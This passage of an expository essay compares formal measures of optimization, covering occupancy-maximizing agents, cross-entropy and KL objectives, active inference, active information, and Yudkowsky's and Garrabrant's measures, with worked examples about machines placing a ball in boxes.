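Here H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at time t, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the state that follows. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With β = 0, only the entropy of the agent's actions counts. Choosing evenly among nine moves gives log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, per step. An agent that can do so forever, with γ = 0.9, has a total value of about 32 bits. A dead agent has only one action, staying put, so its value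 is zero.

The resulting behaviour looks purposeful. In one test, an agent moves among four rooms with food in the corners, uses a unit of energy at every step, and dies when it runs out. It roams through all four rooms, but when its energy is low it heads for food with almost no variation. An agent rewarded for eating spends most of its time near one food source. In another test, a mouse teases a cat and leads it around an obstacle, leaving the food unguarded. The mouse circles in both directions about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive goes clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time. A four-legged robot in a physics simulation learns to stay upright, walk, jump and spin.

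That robot and Berseth's humanoid both learn not to fall. The humanoid avoids falling because falls produce unfamiliar states, and the robot avoids it because a fall ends the episode and all its choices. Their objectives measure different things, since one concerns the states an agent visits and the other the variety of its choices. Still, neither a decrease nor an increase in entropy can be what makes staying upright an achievement.

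Occupancy agents seem to want to survive because entropy is log₂ n minus the divergence from uniform, as the previous section showed. For the ball in the boxes, log₂ n cancelled because the number of boxes never changed. Here n is the number of available actions, which can be nine for a living agent but is always one for a dead agent, which makes log₂ n zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also consider an objective without the log₂ n term. An agent's maximum score is then zero in every state, alive or dead, and it wanders at random without regard to danger. With β = 0, the same thing would happen if a programmer gave dead agents nine actions that did nothing.

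The goal of survival therefore comes from which actions are available in each state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that energy levels and inescapable states are "critical for generating interesting behaviors". Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, likewise argues that these agents look goal-directed because of a "survival instinct" implicit in how the designer divides the system into actions and states.

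The weights also affect what the agent does. In one demonstration, an agent can open or close a fence that confines a randomly moving pet, and the pet's position counts as part of the state. With β = 0, the fence is open about half the time. With β = 1, the agent leaves it open almost always, because a roaming pet makes the next state harder to predict. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the same weight can also attract an agent to pure noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a small example with both weights equal to one. The agent chooses once between READ, whose result depends on an unknown bit that is already fixed, and NOISE, which leads to one of two results at random. It then has no more choices. If it picks READ with probability p, its value is the entropy of that choice plus 1 − p bits. This is greatest at p = 1/3,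 so the agent picks NOISE twice as often as READ.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares occupancy agents with active inference agents in a five-by-five grid that has food sources in two opposite corners. An agent can tell whether a source has food only by going there. The active inference agents have a target distribution that gives starvation a low probability and treats all other states alike. They mostly stay around one source, where they can both eat and see whether there is food. The occupancy agents have no target distribution, and they travel between the two sources when they have the energy. Both kinds of agent avoid starvation. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote built this into the active inference agents through the target distribution, and into the occupancy agents by giving a starved agent no action except staying where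 it is.

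## What changes if success is closeness to a target distribution?

Entropy reduction gives machine B the maximum score because the calculation doesn't include which box the owner wants. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* adds this preference through a target distribution q, which determines the length of each outcome's label in Wentworth's code. On a building site, for example, a finished house would get a much shorter label than a heap of lumber.

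The achieved distribution p describes how the site turns out. The target distribution q describes only what the crew is working toward, so nobody has to believe the site will turn out that way.

### Turning a utility function into a distribution

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and each outcome x has a utility u(x). We want label lengths that fall steadily as utility rises. Since utilities have no fixed zero or unit, Wentworth is free to look for constants α > 0 and β that make the utilities into logarithms of probabilities:

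ln q(x) = αu(x) + β

Taking exponentials gives q(x) = exp(β) exp(αu(x)), which is always positive. The probabilities must also add up to one, and this fixes β. If Z is the sum of exp(αu(x)) over all the outcomes, then

q(x) = exp(αu(x)) / Z

α can be any positive number, so each utility function has a family of target distributions. A large α puts nearly all the probability on the best outcomes, and a small one spreads it almost evenly. Powers of 2 work as well as powers of e and give answers in bits, so from here on q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z, with Z adjusted so the probabilities still sum to 1.

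The average label length is the cross-entropy of p with q. Substituting the formula for q gives

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)
= −Σ p(x) [αu(x) − log₂ Z]
= log₂ Z − α E[u]

No action changes log₂ Z, so any increase in expected utility lowers cross-entropy in proportion. The two quantities therefore rank all actions identically. Conversely, we can derive a utility function from any q without zeros by setting u(x) = log₂ q(x).

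In the box example, suppose the owner relaxes the old ranking and gives boxes 1 and 2 a utility of 1 and the other six a utility of 0. Let 2^α = 27, so α is about 4.75. Then Z = 27 + 27 + 6 = 60, and q assigns 27/60 = 0.45 to each of boxes 1 and 2 and 1/60 to each of the others. Describing a ball in box 1 or 2 takes 1.15 bits, and describing one in any other box takes 5.91.

### Cross-entropy and divergence are different objectives

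Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p||q)

Wentworth interprets the first part as making the world more predictable and the second as making it resemble q. The post mistakenly reverses the divergence, writing it as D(q||p), as a reviewer pointed out in the comments. The order matters because q gives box 2 a probability of 45 per cent, but machine A never leaves the ball there. D(q||p) is therefore infinite, and so is the sum as printed, whereas A's cross-entropy is 1.15 bits.

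The figures below are in bits, except for expected utility. The last row adds a machine that picks a box at random with the probabilities in q.

| Process | Expected utility | Entropy | KL divergence from q | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.72 | 4.72 |
| Machine A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Machine B | 0 | 0 | 5.91 | 5.91 |
| Machine C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
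| Copy of q | 0.90 | 1.63 | 0 | 1.63 |

The measures in the last two columns both fix the defect in entropy reduction. Machine B, which scored as high as A on entropy reduction, now does worse than no machine. The machine that always carries the ball from box 8 to box 1 scored zero on entropy reduction, but it lowers cross-entropy by about 4.75 bits.

But A and C compare differently in the two columns. Their cross-entropies are equal because the owner is equally happy with boxes 1 and 2. C's divergence is 1 bit lower than A's, and that bit is the entropy of C's choice between the two boxes. The copying machine has the best possible divergence, although it puts the ball in a worthless box one time in ten.

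If a process can bring about any distribution, minimizing cross-entropy puts all the probability on the best outcome, or on several equally good ones, while minimizing divergence makes p equal q. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call these two goals the evidence objective and the divergence objective. They took a target with two humps, centred on 1 and 4, and fitted a second two-humped distribution to it under each objective in turn. The fitted distribution collapsed into a very sharp spike at the target's highest point under the evidence objective, but matched the target almost exactly under the divergence objective.

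Some goals make sense only under the second objective. The card dealer from earlier wants every order of the deck to be equally likely, so q is uniform. Cross-entropy is then the same whatever the dealer does, because a uniform q corresponds to a utility function that assigns every order the same value, but D(p||q) falls with every shuffle. The dealer cares about the distribution itself, and no utility function over individual orders can express that goal.

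For the owner of the boxes, divergence is harder to defend. Rearranging the formulas above gives

D(p||q) = log₂ Z − α E[u] − H(p)

Lowering the divergence therefore means raising E[u] + H(p)/α. A bit of entropy is worth 1/α units of utility, or about 0.21 in the example, so changing α can reverse the ranking of two processes. Compared with leaving the ball alone, machine A gains 0.75 in expected utility and loses 3 bits of entropy, so it scores better only if α is more than 4. With α = 3, the divergence is 0.71 bits with no machine and 1.46 bits with A. The owner's preferences are the same as before, but A now scores worse than no machine even though it never fails. Cross-entropy ranks A first for every positive α.

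Millidge and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes minimize divergence. When one option succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the second about one time in ten. They then succeed 82 per cent of the time, when always choosing the first would give them 90. Psychologists call this probability matching and often treat it as irrational, but a divergence minimizer would do the same if its target gave the options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. That target needs a separate justification. If we treat the two success rates as utilities, the construction above gives odds of 2^(0.8α) to 1, which is nine to one only if α is close to 4.

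They also argue that minimizing divergence explains curiosity. The entropy of an agent's observations equals the information they carry about hidden facts plus the noise that remains once those facts are known. Minimizing divergence rewards entropy, so it rewards informative observations, but it rewards noise at the same rate. Two sources that produce the same distribution of observations have the same divergence from q, even if one reveals something hidden and the other is only noise.

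### Holding entropy fixed

If entropy cannot change, minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing divergence. Wentworth has thermodynamics in mind, where entropy is often beyond anyone's control, but also gives a method for cases where it can be controlled. Suppose someone can set a variable by either flipping a coin or rolling a die. The coin has 1 bit of entropy and the die about 2.6, so the choice affects the total. Wentworth redescribes the situation so that the flip and the roll both always happen and both results are recorded. The person chooses only which result to copy, and the entropy is about 3.6 bits either way. The new target ignores the added variables by treating all their values as equally likely.

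We can do the same for the boxes by recording the ball's starting box and one coin toss along with its final box. Machines A and B ignore the coin, and C uses it to choose between boxes 1 and 2. If no machine acts, the final box is the starting box. In every case the start and the toss together determine where the ball ends up, so the whole record has 3 + 1 = 4 bits of entropy. The extended target is

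q′(start, toss, final) = 1/8 × 1/2 × q(final)

The factors 1/8 and 1/2 add 4 bits to every label, and subtracting the record's entropy takes them away again:

D(p′||q′) = H(p, q) + 4 − 4 = H(p, q)

The divergence for the full record is exactly the old cross-entropy, so A and C now tie at 1.15 bits.

The device works, but it weakens Wentworth's description of optimization as making the world look like q. No machine in the example can reach zero divergence any more, because q′ makes the final box independent of the start and the toss, while in the record the start and the toss determine the final box. The lowest divergence a machine can reach is 1.15 bits, which it achieves by using only boxes 1 and 2, in any proportion. The copying machine looked perfect only because we left the source of its randomness out of the description.

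### Which distribution comes first

D(p||q) averages over the outcomes a process actually produces. It penalizes the process for producing outcomes that the target makes improbable, and it is infinite if the process ever produces an outcome to which q gives zero probability. The penalty for omitting outcomes is fairly small. A process can leave out half of what the target includes and still have a modest divergence, as Machine A does when it leaves out box 2 and has a divergence of 1.15 bits.

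D(q||p) averages over the target instead. It penalizes a process for producing too rarely the outcomes that q makes probable, and it is infinite if the process never produces one of them. Machines A, B and C all score infinity because each leaves at least six boxes permanently empty.

The numbers are finite if each machine slips 8 per cent of the time and leaves the ball in a box chosen at random. Machine A then puts the ball in box 1 with probability 0.93 and in each other box with probability 0.01. Its D(p||q) is 0.87 bits, better than the 1.72 bits for no machine. Its D(q||p) is 2.07 bits, worse than the 1.37 bits for no machine, mainly because it almost never puts the ball in box 2. For machine C, with the same rate of slips, both divergences are about 0.02 bits or less.

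Only D(p||q) is part of the cross-entropy, so only that order is linked to expected utility. The reverse order, D(q||p), would suit someone who wants every outcome on a list to occur from time to time, such as an inspector who needs examples of each kind of fault.

### Bits or utility in other units

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, accept that Wentworth's equivalence is as strong as it could be, but deny that it gives a useful measure in bits. Because H(p, q) = log₂ Z − αE[u], the number of bits by which one action beats another is α times the difference in their expected utilities. In the example, machine A lowers cross-entropy by 3.57 bits. If the owner writes the utilities as 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, and α stays the same, the reduction doubles to 7.13 bits, even though the boxes, the machine and the owner's preferences haven't changed.

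Some comparisons hold at every scale. Machine A's gain is always three times the size of machine B's loss, and a gain never turns into a loss. But we could already make these comparisons with expected utility, and the appeal of bits was that they have a fixed size.

The objection also undermines Wentworth's claim, in the exchange with localdeity, that satisfying an easy goal should count as little optimization. Suppose a fraction f of all states are good, with utility 1, and the rest have utility 0. Going from complete uncertainty to guaranteed success lowers cross-entropy by α(1 − f). This is α/4 for the person who likes three quarters of all states, and just under α for someone who likes only one state in 1,024. The hard goal therefore scores about four times as much as the easy one. If we instead measure the goals by the chance of success in a random world, the hard one scores 10 bits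 and the easy one 0.42 bits, a ratio of about 24. We could choose a different α for each goal to make the scores follow difficulty, but the preferences don't determine which α to choose.

A different problem appears when the set of outcomes is infinite. If each extra paperclip adds 1 unit of utility and there is no limit to the number of paperclips, then Z is infinite and q does not exist. Unlimited negative utility is less of a problem, since very bad outcomes get probabilities close to zero. Sonata Green, the commenter who gave the pigeon example, explains the problem in terms of codes. Each larger number of cubby-holes needs a shorter label, but label lengths are whole numbers and cannot keep getting shorter forever.

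Wentworth responds by capping the number of paperclips at N and then letting N grow. With α = 1, the label for n paperclips is about N + 1 − n bits long. As N grows, every label becomes infinitely long, but the label for five paperclips is always 2 bits shorter than the label for three. These differences in length are enough to choose between actions with finite expected utilities, but not to define closeness to a target distribution. The weights 2ⁿ have an infinite sum, so they form what statisticians call an improper distribution. This leaves no proper distribution for p to match, and D(p||q) can fall below zero without limit.

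### Earlier versions of the same conversion

Wentworth guessed that Friston had probably said all this already, and other researchers had also found much of it. In *A conversion between utility and information*, Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three requirements on rewards. Rewards must be real numbers, and more probable events must have higher rewards. Rewards must also add, so that the reward for coffee and a croissant equals the reward for coffee plus the reward for a croissant given that one already has coffee. Since the corresponding probabilities multiply, the only function that meets all three requirements is r(x) = k log Pr(x), with k positive.

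The result depends mostly on the third requirement. Ortega and Braun defend it by saying that an observer may see purpose in a system with no explicit reward, because some of its histories are more probable than others. By that standard, a tilted shelf that rolls the ball into box 8 would count as desiring box 8. The requirement is more natural as a way of designing an agent, since a designer would like good histories to be probable.

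They also state the exponential construction for any countable set of outcomes whose desirability has an upper limit. An upper limit is not enough, because infinitely many equally desirable outcomes would still make the normalizing sum infinite. A later version, *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010), avoids the problem by assuming finite spaces. It also shows that the distribution matching a utility function maximizes expected utility plus a multiple of entropy. The multiplier, which they call a temperature, corresponds to 1/α. As the temperature approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the best outcome, and as it grows, the distribution becomes uniform.

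In one example from the earlier paper, an agent watches a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The agent estimates the chance of heads from the tosses so far, starting from one half. At first the cross-entropy is 1 bit per toss, of which 0.53 is divergence. As the estimate improves, the divergence falls to zero, leaving the coin's own entropy of 0.47 bits. This agent lowers cross-entropy by changing its model to fit the world, whereas Wentworth's optimizer keeps q fixed and changes the world. We could not tell from the fall in cross-entropy alone which of the two had happened.

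*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009), a paper on control, adds a baseline by assuming that a system has passive dynamics, the way it behaves if nobody intervenes. An agent may replace these with other probabilities, but its total cost is the cost of the state it reaches plus the KL divergence of its chosen behaviour from the passive behaviour. In the paper's simplest example, a fair coin has a state cost of 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38 in natural-log units, when the agent biases the coin to land heads 27 per cent of the time. The total is 0.5 if the agent leaves the coin fair and 0.69 if it makes the coin land tails every time.

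The agent must give zero probability to anything that is impossible under the passive dynamics. This rule keeps the divergence finite, and Todorov notes that it also stops the agent from jumping straight to its goal.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, combine both costs into one divergence. If p₀(x) is the passive probability of a trajectory x, and R(x) its total cost, then

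E[R] + D(p||p₀) = D(p||ψ), where ψ(x) = p₀(x) exp(−R(x))

The best p is ψ divided by its sum. The target is therefore the baseline distribution, reweighted to favour low-cost trajectories. If the baseline is uniform, this is the same construction as Wentworth's, with utility equal to minus the cost.

KL control penalizes what entropy reduction counts as the achievement. The baseline for the boxes is uniform, so the penalty, D(p||p₀), is just the fall in entropy. This gives a reason to prefer machine C to machine A if precision takes a lot of resources. Todorov finds that the total cost is lower when several routes lead to the goal, and describes this as a preference for error tolerance.

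Kappen and colleagues tested their method on towers of blocks. In one task, the program had to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring of four positions. Going left and going right were equally good, so the solution made them equally likely as the first move. Another task had no goal position, and the cost depended on the entropy of how 40 blocks were spread over eight positions. A single tower has the lowest cost, whichever of the eight positions it stands on.

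Active inference, the theory behind Friston's reply to the dark-room problem, uses the target distribution in a third way. Its agents choose actions to minimize a quantity called expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, divide this into two terms:

expected free energy ≈ −E[ln q(o)] − expected information gain

Here o is a future observation and q is the agent's desired distribution over observations. The first term, called extrinsic value, is the cross-entropy with the target. The second rewards observations that give the agent information about hidden states. They found that a more direct extension of free energy into the future discourages exploration, and proposed an alternative that starts from the divergence between expected and desired futures.

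Unlike Wentworth, active inference theorists also use q for what the agent expects. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) asks why utility should have anything to do with probability, since people can expect an illness without wanting one. It concludes that planning by active inference is ordinary decision theory in different notation as long as the utilities and log probabilities coincide, which the theory's supporters usually stipulate. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) adds that giving each agent its own utility function seems hard to reconcile with the physicalist philosophy behind active inference.

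Researchers are still working out how these objectives differ. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, cite Wentworth's identity as one case of a more general result that probabilities and rewards can be exchanged without changing preferences. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, sort planning methods by their entropy terms. Plain inference toward a target gives KL control, which can rely on lucky events that the agent's actions cannot bring about. Nuijten and colleagues therefore add a term for the entropy of the agent's actions, which turns the problem into minimizing cross-entropy, or maximizing expected reward. Further entropy terms give the full objective of active inference. In three small grid worlds where agents benefited from gathering information,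 the full objective outperformed versions that left out either kind of correction.

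## What changes if the goal is a set of outcomes or a ranking?

A target distribution needs a probability for every outcome, and utilities supply those probabilities only after somebody chooses a scale. To state a goal, the owner of the boxes may only need to list the boxes that count as success, or say which boxes are better than others.

### Scoring a goal set

Let G be the goal set. If p₀(G) is the baseline probability of an outcome in G, and p(G) is the probability once a process has acted, the process scores

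log₂ [p(G) / p₀(G)]

Suppose the owner would be happy with box 1 or box 2. A ball that nobody touches has a 1/4 chance of being in one of them. Machines A and C always succeed, so each scores log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits. Machine B's probability of success is zero, so its score is minus infinity. Leaving the ball alone scores zero.

This also handles the case of a person who likes three quarters of all possible worlds. A process that always produces a world in the quarter they hate now scores minus infinity instead of 2 bits.

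In *Assessing, Testing and Estimating the Amount of Fine-Tuning*, Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022) call this quantity active information and use it to estimate how much knowledge of a problem somebody has built into a search program. In their main example, the program multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by a factor that grows exponentially with how well the outcome meets the specification. The machine that copied q in the previous section does this. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time and scores log₂(0.9/0.25), or about 1.85 bits. Heavier weights would raise the score toward 2 bits but never above it, because p(G) cannot exceed one.

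*The Famine of Forte* (2016) interprets a gain of b bits as equivalent to a uniform draw from a space 2ᵇ times smaller. The copying machine succeeds as often as a uniform draw from about 2.2 boxes, two of them good. Large gains are rare, since at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of all possible strategies gain b bits or more. For the boxes, the average strategy succeeds a quarter of the time, so at most half of all strategies can succeed at least half of the time.

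A goal set omits the owner's preferences among the outcomes in it, so A and C tie even though the owner prefers box 1 to box 2. It also does not distinguish between failures, so a machine that always chooses box 3 does as badly as machine B. Both score minus infinity, while a machine that succeeds once in a million trials scores about −18 bits.

The result also depends on where the owner draws the line. Compare a safe machine, which always leaves the ball in box 2, with a gambling machine, which leaves it in box 1 or box 8 with equal chance. Their scores, in bits, are:

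| Goal set | Safe machine | Gambling machine |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | −∞ | 2 |
| Boxes 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Boxes 1 to 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Boxes 1 to 7 | 0.19 | −0.81 |

The gambling machine scores best only under the strictest standard. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer give an example in which the standard is a pass mark. Test scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Suppose studying raises a student's expected score by one point. If the pass mark equals the average for unprepared students, studying improves the chance of passing from 50 to 84 per cent, a gain of 0.75 bits. If the pass mark is three points higher, the same amount of learning improves the chance from 0.13 to 2.3 per cent, a gain of 4.1 bits.

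Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer suggest either fixing the threshold in advance or taking it from the result of an earlier search. Another option is to set it at the outcome the process reached.

### Doing at least as well

Yudkowsky's measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, does this. The score of an outcome x is the negative logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least as well:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p₀(y), summed over all y ≽ x

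In the box example, k of the eight outcomes are at least as good as box k, so box k scores log₂(8/k). Box 1 scores 3 bits, box 2 scores 2, box 4 scores 1 and box 8 scores 0. Yudkowsky scores single outcomes, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends the measure to a process by averaging the scores of the outcomes the process produces. Machine A then scores 3 bits, machine C scores (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and machine B scores 0, which matches the owner's order.

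Biologists arrived at the same formula separately. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) calls it functional information and credits it to Szostak and coworkers. There are about a million RNA sequences ten units long. If 1,024 of them perform some task at least as well as a given sequence, that sequence has 10 bits of functional information, and the best sequence has 20 bits. The number is meaningful only for a stated task, because an enzyme that scores highly for speeding up one reaction scores zero or nearly zero for most others.

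A ranking also removes the need to decide where the system ends. Machine A gives off waste heat as it works, so total entropy does not fall. But if the owner cares only about the ball, every arrangement with the ball in box 1 ranks equally high, regardless of the heat. These arrangements have a combined baseline probability of 1/8, so A scores 3 bits even when we include the whole room. Yudkowsky uses the example of a switch that determines whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position releases at least a bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon, which doesn't affect the ranking.

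The measure has an odd zero. An untouched ball is equally likely to be in any box, so its average score is

(3 + 2 + 1.42 + 1 + 0.68 + 0.42 + 0.19 + 0)/8 ≈ 1.09 bits

The worst outcome scores zero and every other outcome scores more, so doing nothing scores above zero on average. This average rises toward log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits, as the number of boxes grows. Altair similarly notices that a state in the middle of the ranking scores one bit. He says it feels as though the average state should score zero and the worst state less than zero.

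Altair suggests treating the score like voltage, which matters only as a difference between two points. His "relative optimization" is the score of the final state minus the score of the starting state. Averaged over the eight starting boxes, machine A gains 1.91 bits, C gains 1.41, B loses 1.09, and an untouched ball gains nothing. Some systems drift up or down the ranking by themselves, so he also subtracts the average default change in another draft, *The optimization toolbox*. If the shelf is tilted so steeply that every ball rolls into box 8, the default is a loss of 1.09 bits, and a wedge that holds the ball in place scores 1.09 bits.

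Moving the zero does not change how processes compare, and some of the comparisons are strange. A machine that always leaves the ball in box 4, which is in the better half of the ranking, scores exactly 1 bit. An untouched ball scores slightly more on average because it is sometimes in box 1 or 2, where the logarithmic score is highest.

Yudkowsky also wants to use the number as evidence of an optimizer, because he thinks highly optimized events strongly suggest one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* replies that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. If we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though its baseline probability is only 1/1,024. To judge the evidence, we need the probability of the actual outcome both with and without an optimizer. The objection seems right, but it concerns detecting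 an optimizer. The owner, who already knows that a machine is at work, can still use the number as a score.

### Bringing in utilities

A second-best outcome should presumably earn more credit when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore tries replacing probability with utility, measured relative to the worst possible outcome. It calculates what fraction of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is the negative logarithm of that fraction.

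Suppose the boxes are worth 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. Measured from box 8, the utilities are 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 28. Box 2 scores −log₂(13/28), or about 1.11 bits. Adding a ninth box with a utility of −1,000, into which the ball can never fall, raises box 2's score to 2.00 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the measure because of this sensitivity, although they say the effect drives the score arbitrarily low. By their formula, the score instead approaches Yudkowsky's, because the eight real boxes become almost equally good compared with the ninth.

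In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), they instead list what they want from a measure and work out which formulas qualify. The inputs are the baseline p₀, the achieved distribution p and the utility function u. They make six formal requirements:

- Small changes to the inputs do not make the score jump.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number leaves the score the same.
- So does adding a constant to all the utilities.
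- The score is zero if expected utility is the same under p as under p₀.
- If one process achieves higher expected utility than another, it gets a higher score.
- If a process acts like one machine with probability λ and like another the rest of the time, its score is the corresponding weighted average of theirs.

The last of these, convex-linearity, keeps the analogy with Shannon entropy, which averages the information in single outcomes. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should reveal something that would be hard to see from utilities alone.

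Their Proposition 1 shows that the six formal requirements leave only a rescaled expected utility. Any distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so by convex-linearity the score must be an average Σ p(x) f(x), where f(x) is the score for achieving x with certainty. We can therefore treat f as a utility function. By the fifth requirement, f must rank every gamble as u does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result behind expected utility, says that two functions rank all gambles identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So f(x) = a u(x) + b, with a positive. The score for the baseline has to be zero, which fixes b, and the result is

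OP(p₀, p, u) = a (E[u] under p − E[u] under p₀)

The factor a may depend on p₀ and u, but it must halve whenever the utilities double. A clever enough choice of a might still be interesting, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result "moderately strong evidence" that no formula meets all seven requirements. They also say that utility may already be the right measure of optimization and that there may be no more informative one.

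The proof must exclude people who are indifferent to everything. By the second requirement, shrinking all the utilities toward zero cannot change the score. But when the utilities reach zero, every distribution has the same expected utility, so the score must jump to zero, which breaks the first requirement.

A natural choice for a is one divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar choice in one of its models of AI alignment, where every value function runs from exactly 0 to exactly 1. With the boxes worth 8 down to 1, machine A then scores 0.5, C scores 0.43 and B scores −0.5, measured as fractions of the range of utilities rather than in bits. The imaginary ninth box distorts these scores too, because it widens the range from 7 to 1,008 and cuts A's score to about 0.003.

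Cross and colleagues give each optimizer a power setting k rather than trying to score what a process achieves. At k = 0 the optimizer leaves the baseline unchanged. As k increases, expected value never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on the best outcomes. One optimizer that fits this definition reweights the baseline exponentially, as Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer's programs do. Another selects a best outcome whenever k is above zero. A setting of k = 1 can therefore mean a modest improvement or a best outcome, so k can't be used to compare different kinds of optimizer.

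Yudkowsky's measure satisfies convex-linearity once we average it over outcomes. Changing the scale or zero of the utilities doesn't affect it, because it uses only their order. It fails the other three requirements. Doing nothing does not score zero, and the score jumps at ties. If the owner gradually comes to like box 2 more, machine A's score stays at 3 bits until box 2 is as good as box 1, then drops to 2.

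MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that the measure can rank processes differently than expected utility does. Their example has three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, each with a baseline probability of 1/3. These outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. One process always achieves the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3 and its score is 0.58 bits. Another achieves the worst or the best outcome with equal chance, which gives it a lower expected utility of 2 but a higher score of 0.79 bits.

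### Garrabrant's measure

Something has to go, and the agent foundations researcher Scott Garrabrant suggests convex-linearity. His proposal starts with disturbance, a measure of how much an action changes the world regardless of anybody's goals. A process then gets credit for the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well. Any disturbance beyond that is wasted motion. *Optimisation Measures* uses KL divergence for disturbance and gives the formula

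OP = the minimum of D(p₀||p′) over all p′ with E[u] under p′ ≥ E[u] under p

The order of the arguments in D(p₀||p′) is a problem because it makes machine A's score infinite. Only A's own distribution has an expected utility as high as A's, so p′ must put all its probability on box 1. The baseline p₀ gives the other seven boxes positive probability, so the divergence is infinite. Any machine certain to reach the single best outcome would get an infinite score, whether there were eight boxes or a million. Machine C, which is nearly as good, would get 1.9 bits if the boxes are worth 8 down to 1.

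If the order is reversed to D(p′||p₀), machine A scores log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure. The safe machine, which always chooses box 2, shows what Garrabrant means by wasted motion. It also diverges from the baseline by 3 bits, but a distribution that makes each box about half as likely as the one before has the same expected utility, 7, and diverges by only 1.0 bits. The safe machine therefore scores 1.0 bits, and the other 2 bits are precision that the owner doesn't value. For machine C, the distribution that has the same expected utility and diverges least from the baseline makes each box about a third as likely as the one before, so machine C scores 1.6 bits.

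Convex-linearity also fails here. C is an equal mixture of machine A and the safe machine, but it scores 1.6 bits rather than their average of 2.0.

Processes that make things worse need a separate rule. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure accidental damage by the least disturbance needed to return to a state as good as the start. For deliberate harm, they would use the least disturbance needed to do at least as badly. In the reversed order, the rule for accidental damage makes machine B's damage infinite, because B's distribution gives seven boxes zero probability. The rule for deliberate harm gives B −3 bits, the negative of A's score.

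The table below uses the deliberate version and assumes the boxes are worth 8 down to 1. All figures are in bits except the change in expected utility, which is given as a fraction of the range.

| Process | Goal set {1, 2} | Yudkowsky | Expected utility | Garrabrant, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Machine C | 2 | 2.5 | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| Always box 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
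| Always box 4 | −∞ | 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| No machine | 0 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine B | −∞ | 0 | −0.50 | −3 |

The reversed version of Garrabrant's measure is the only one here that gives every process a finite number of bits and also ranks them in the same order as expected utility. But a perfectly reliable machine's score still jumps at ties. If box 2 becomes exactly as good as box 1, A's score falls from 3 bits to 2, as it does under Yudkowsky's measure.

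### Difficulty and desirability

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* doubts that the score should follow expected utility. Someone who wants to maximize income might earn more from a menial job than from successfully robbing a person at gunpoint. Under the fifth requirement, taking the job must then count as more optimization, even though the robbery may be harder to carry out.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept that a measure of difficulty would be reasonable, but weigh against it the intuition that only useful optimization deserves credit. A bank robber who neither enjoys the work nor makes much money from it would not impress them much, however hard the robbery was. They also suggest that a desirable result can indicate how many options someone had, whereas a difficult one cannot, because people don't usually aim for difficulty. They would consider dropping the fourth and fifth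 requirements if someone made a conceptual case for what the measure should capture, but would keep invariance to the scale and zero point of the utilities.

Garrabrant's measure partly settles this. It counts difficulty, meaning improbability under the baseline, but only the difficulty of the easiest equally good result. The robber therefore doesn't score higher for choosing a harder route to a lower income.

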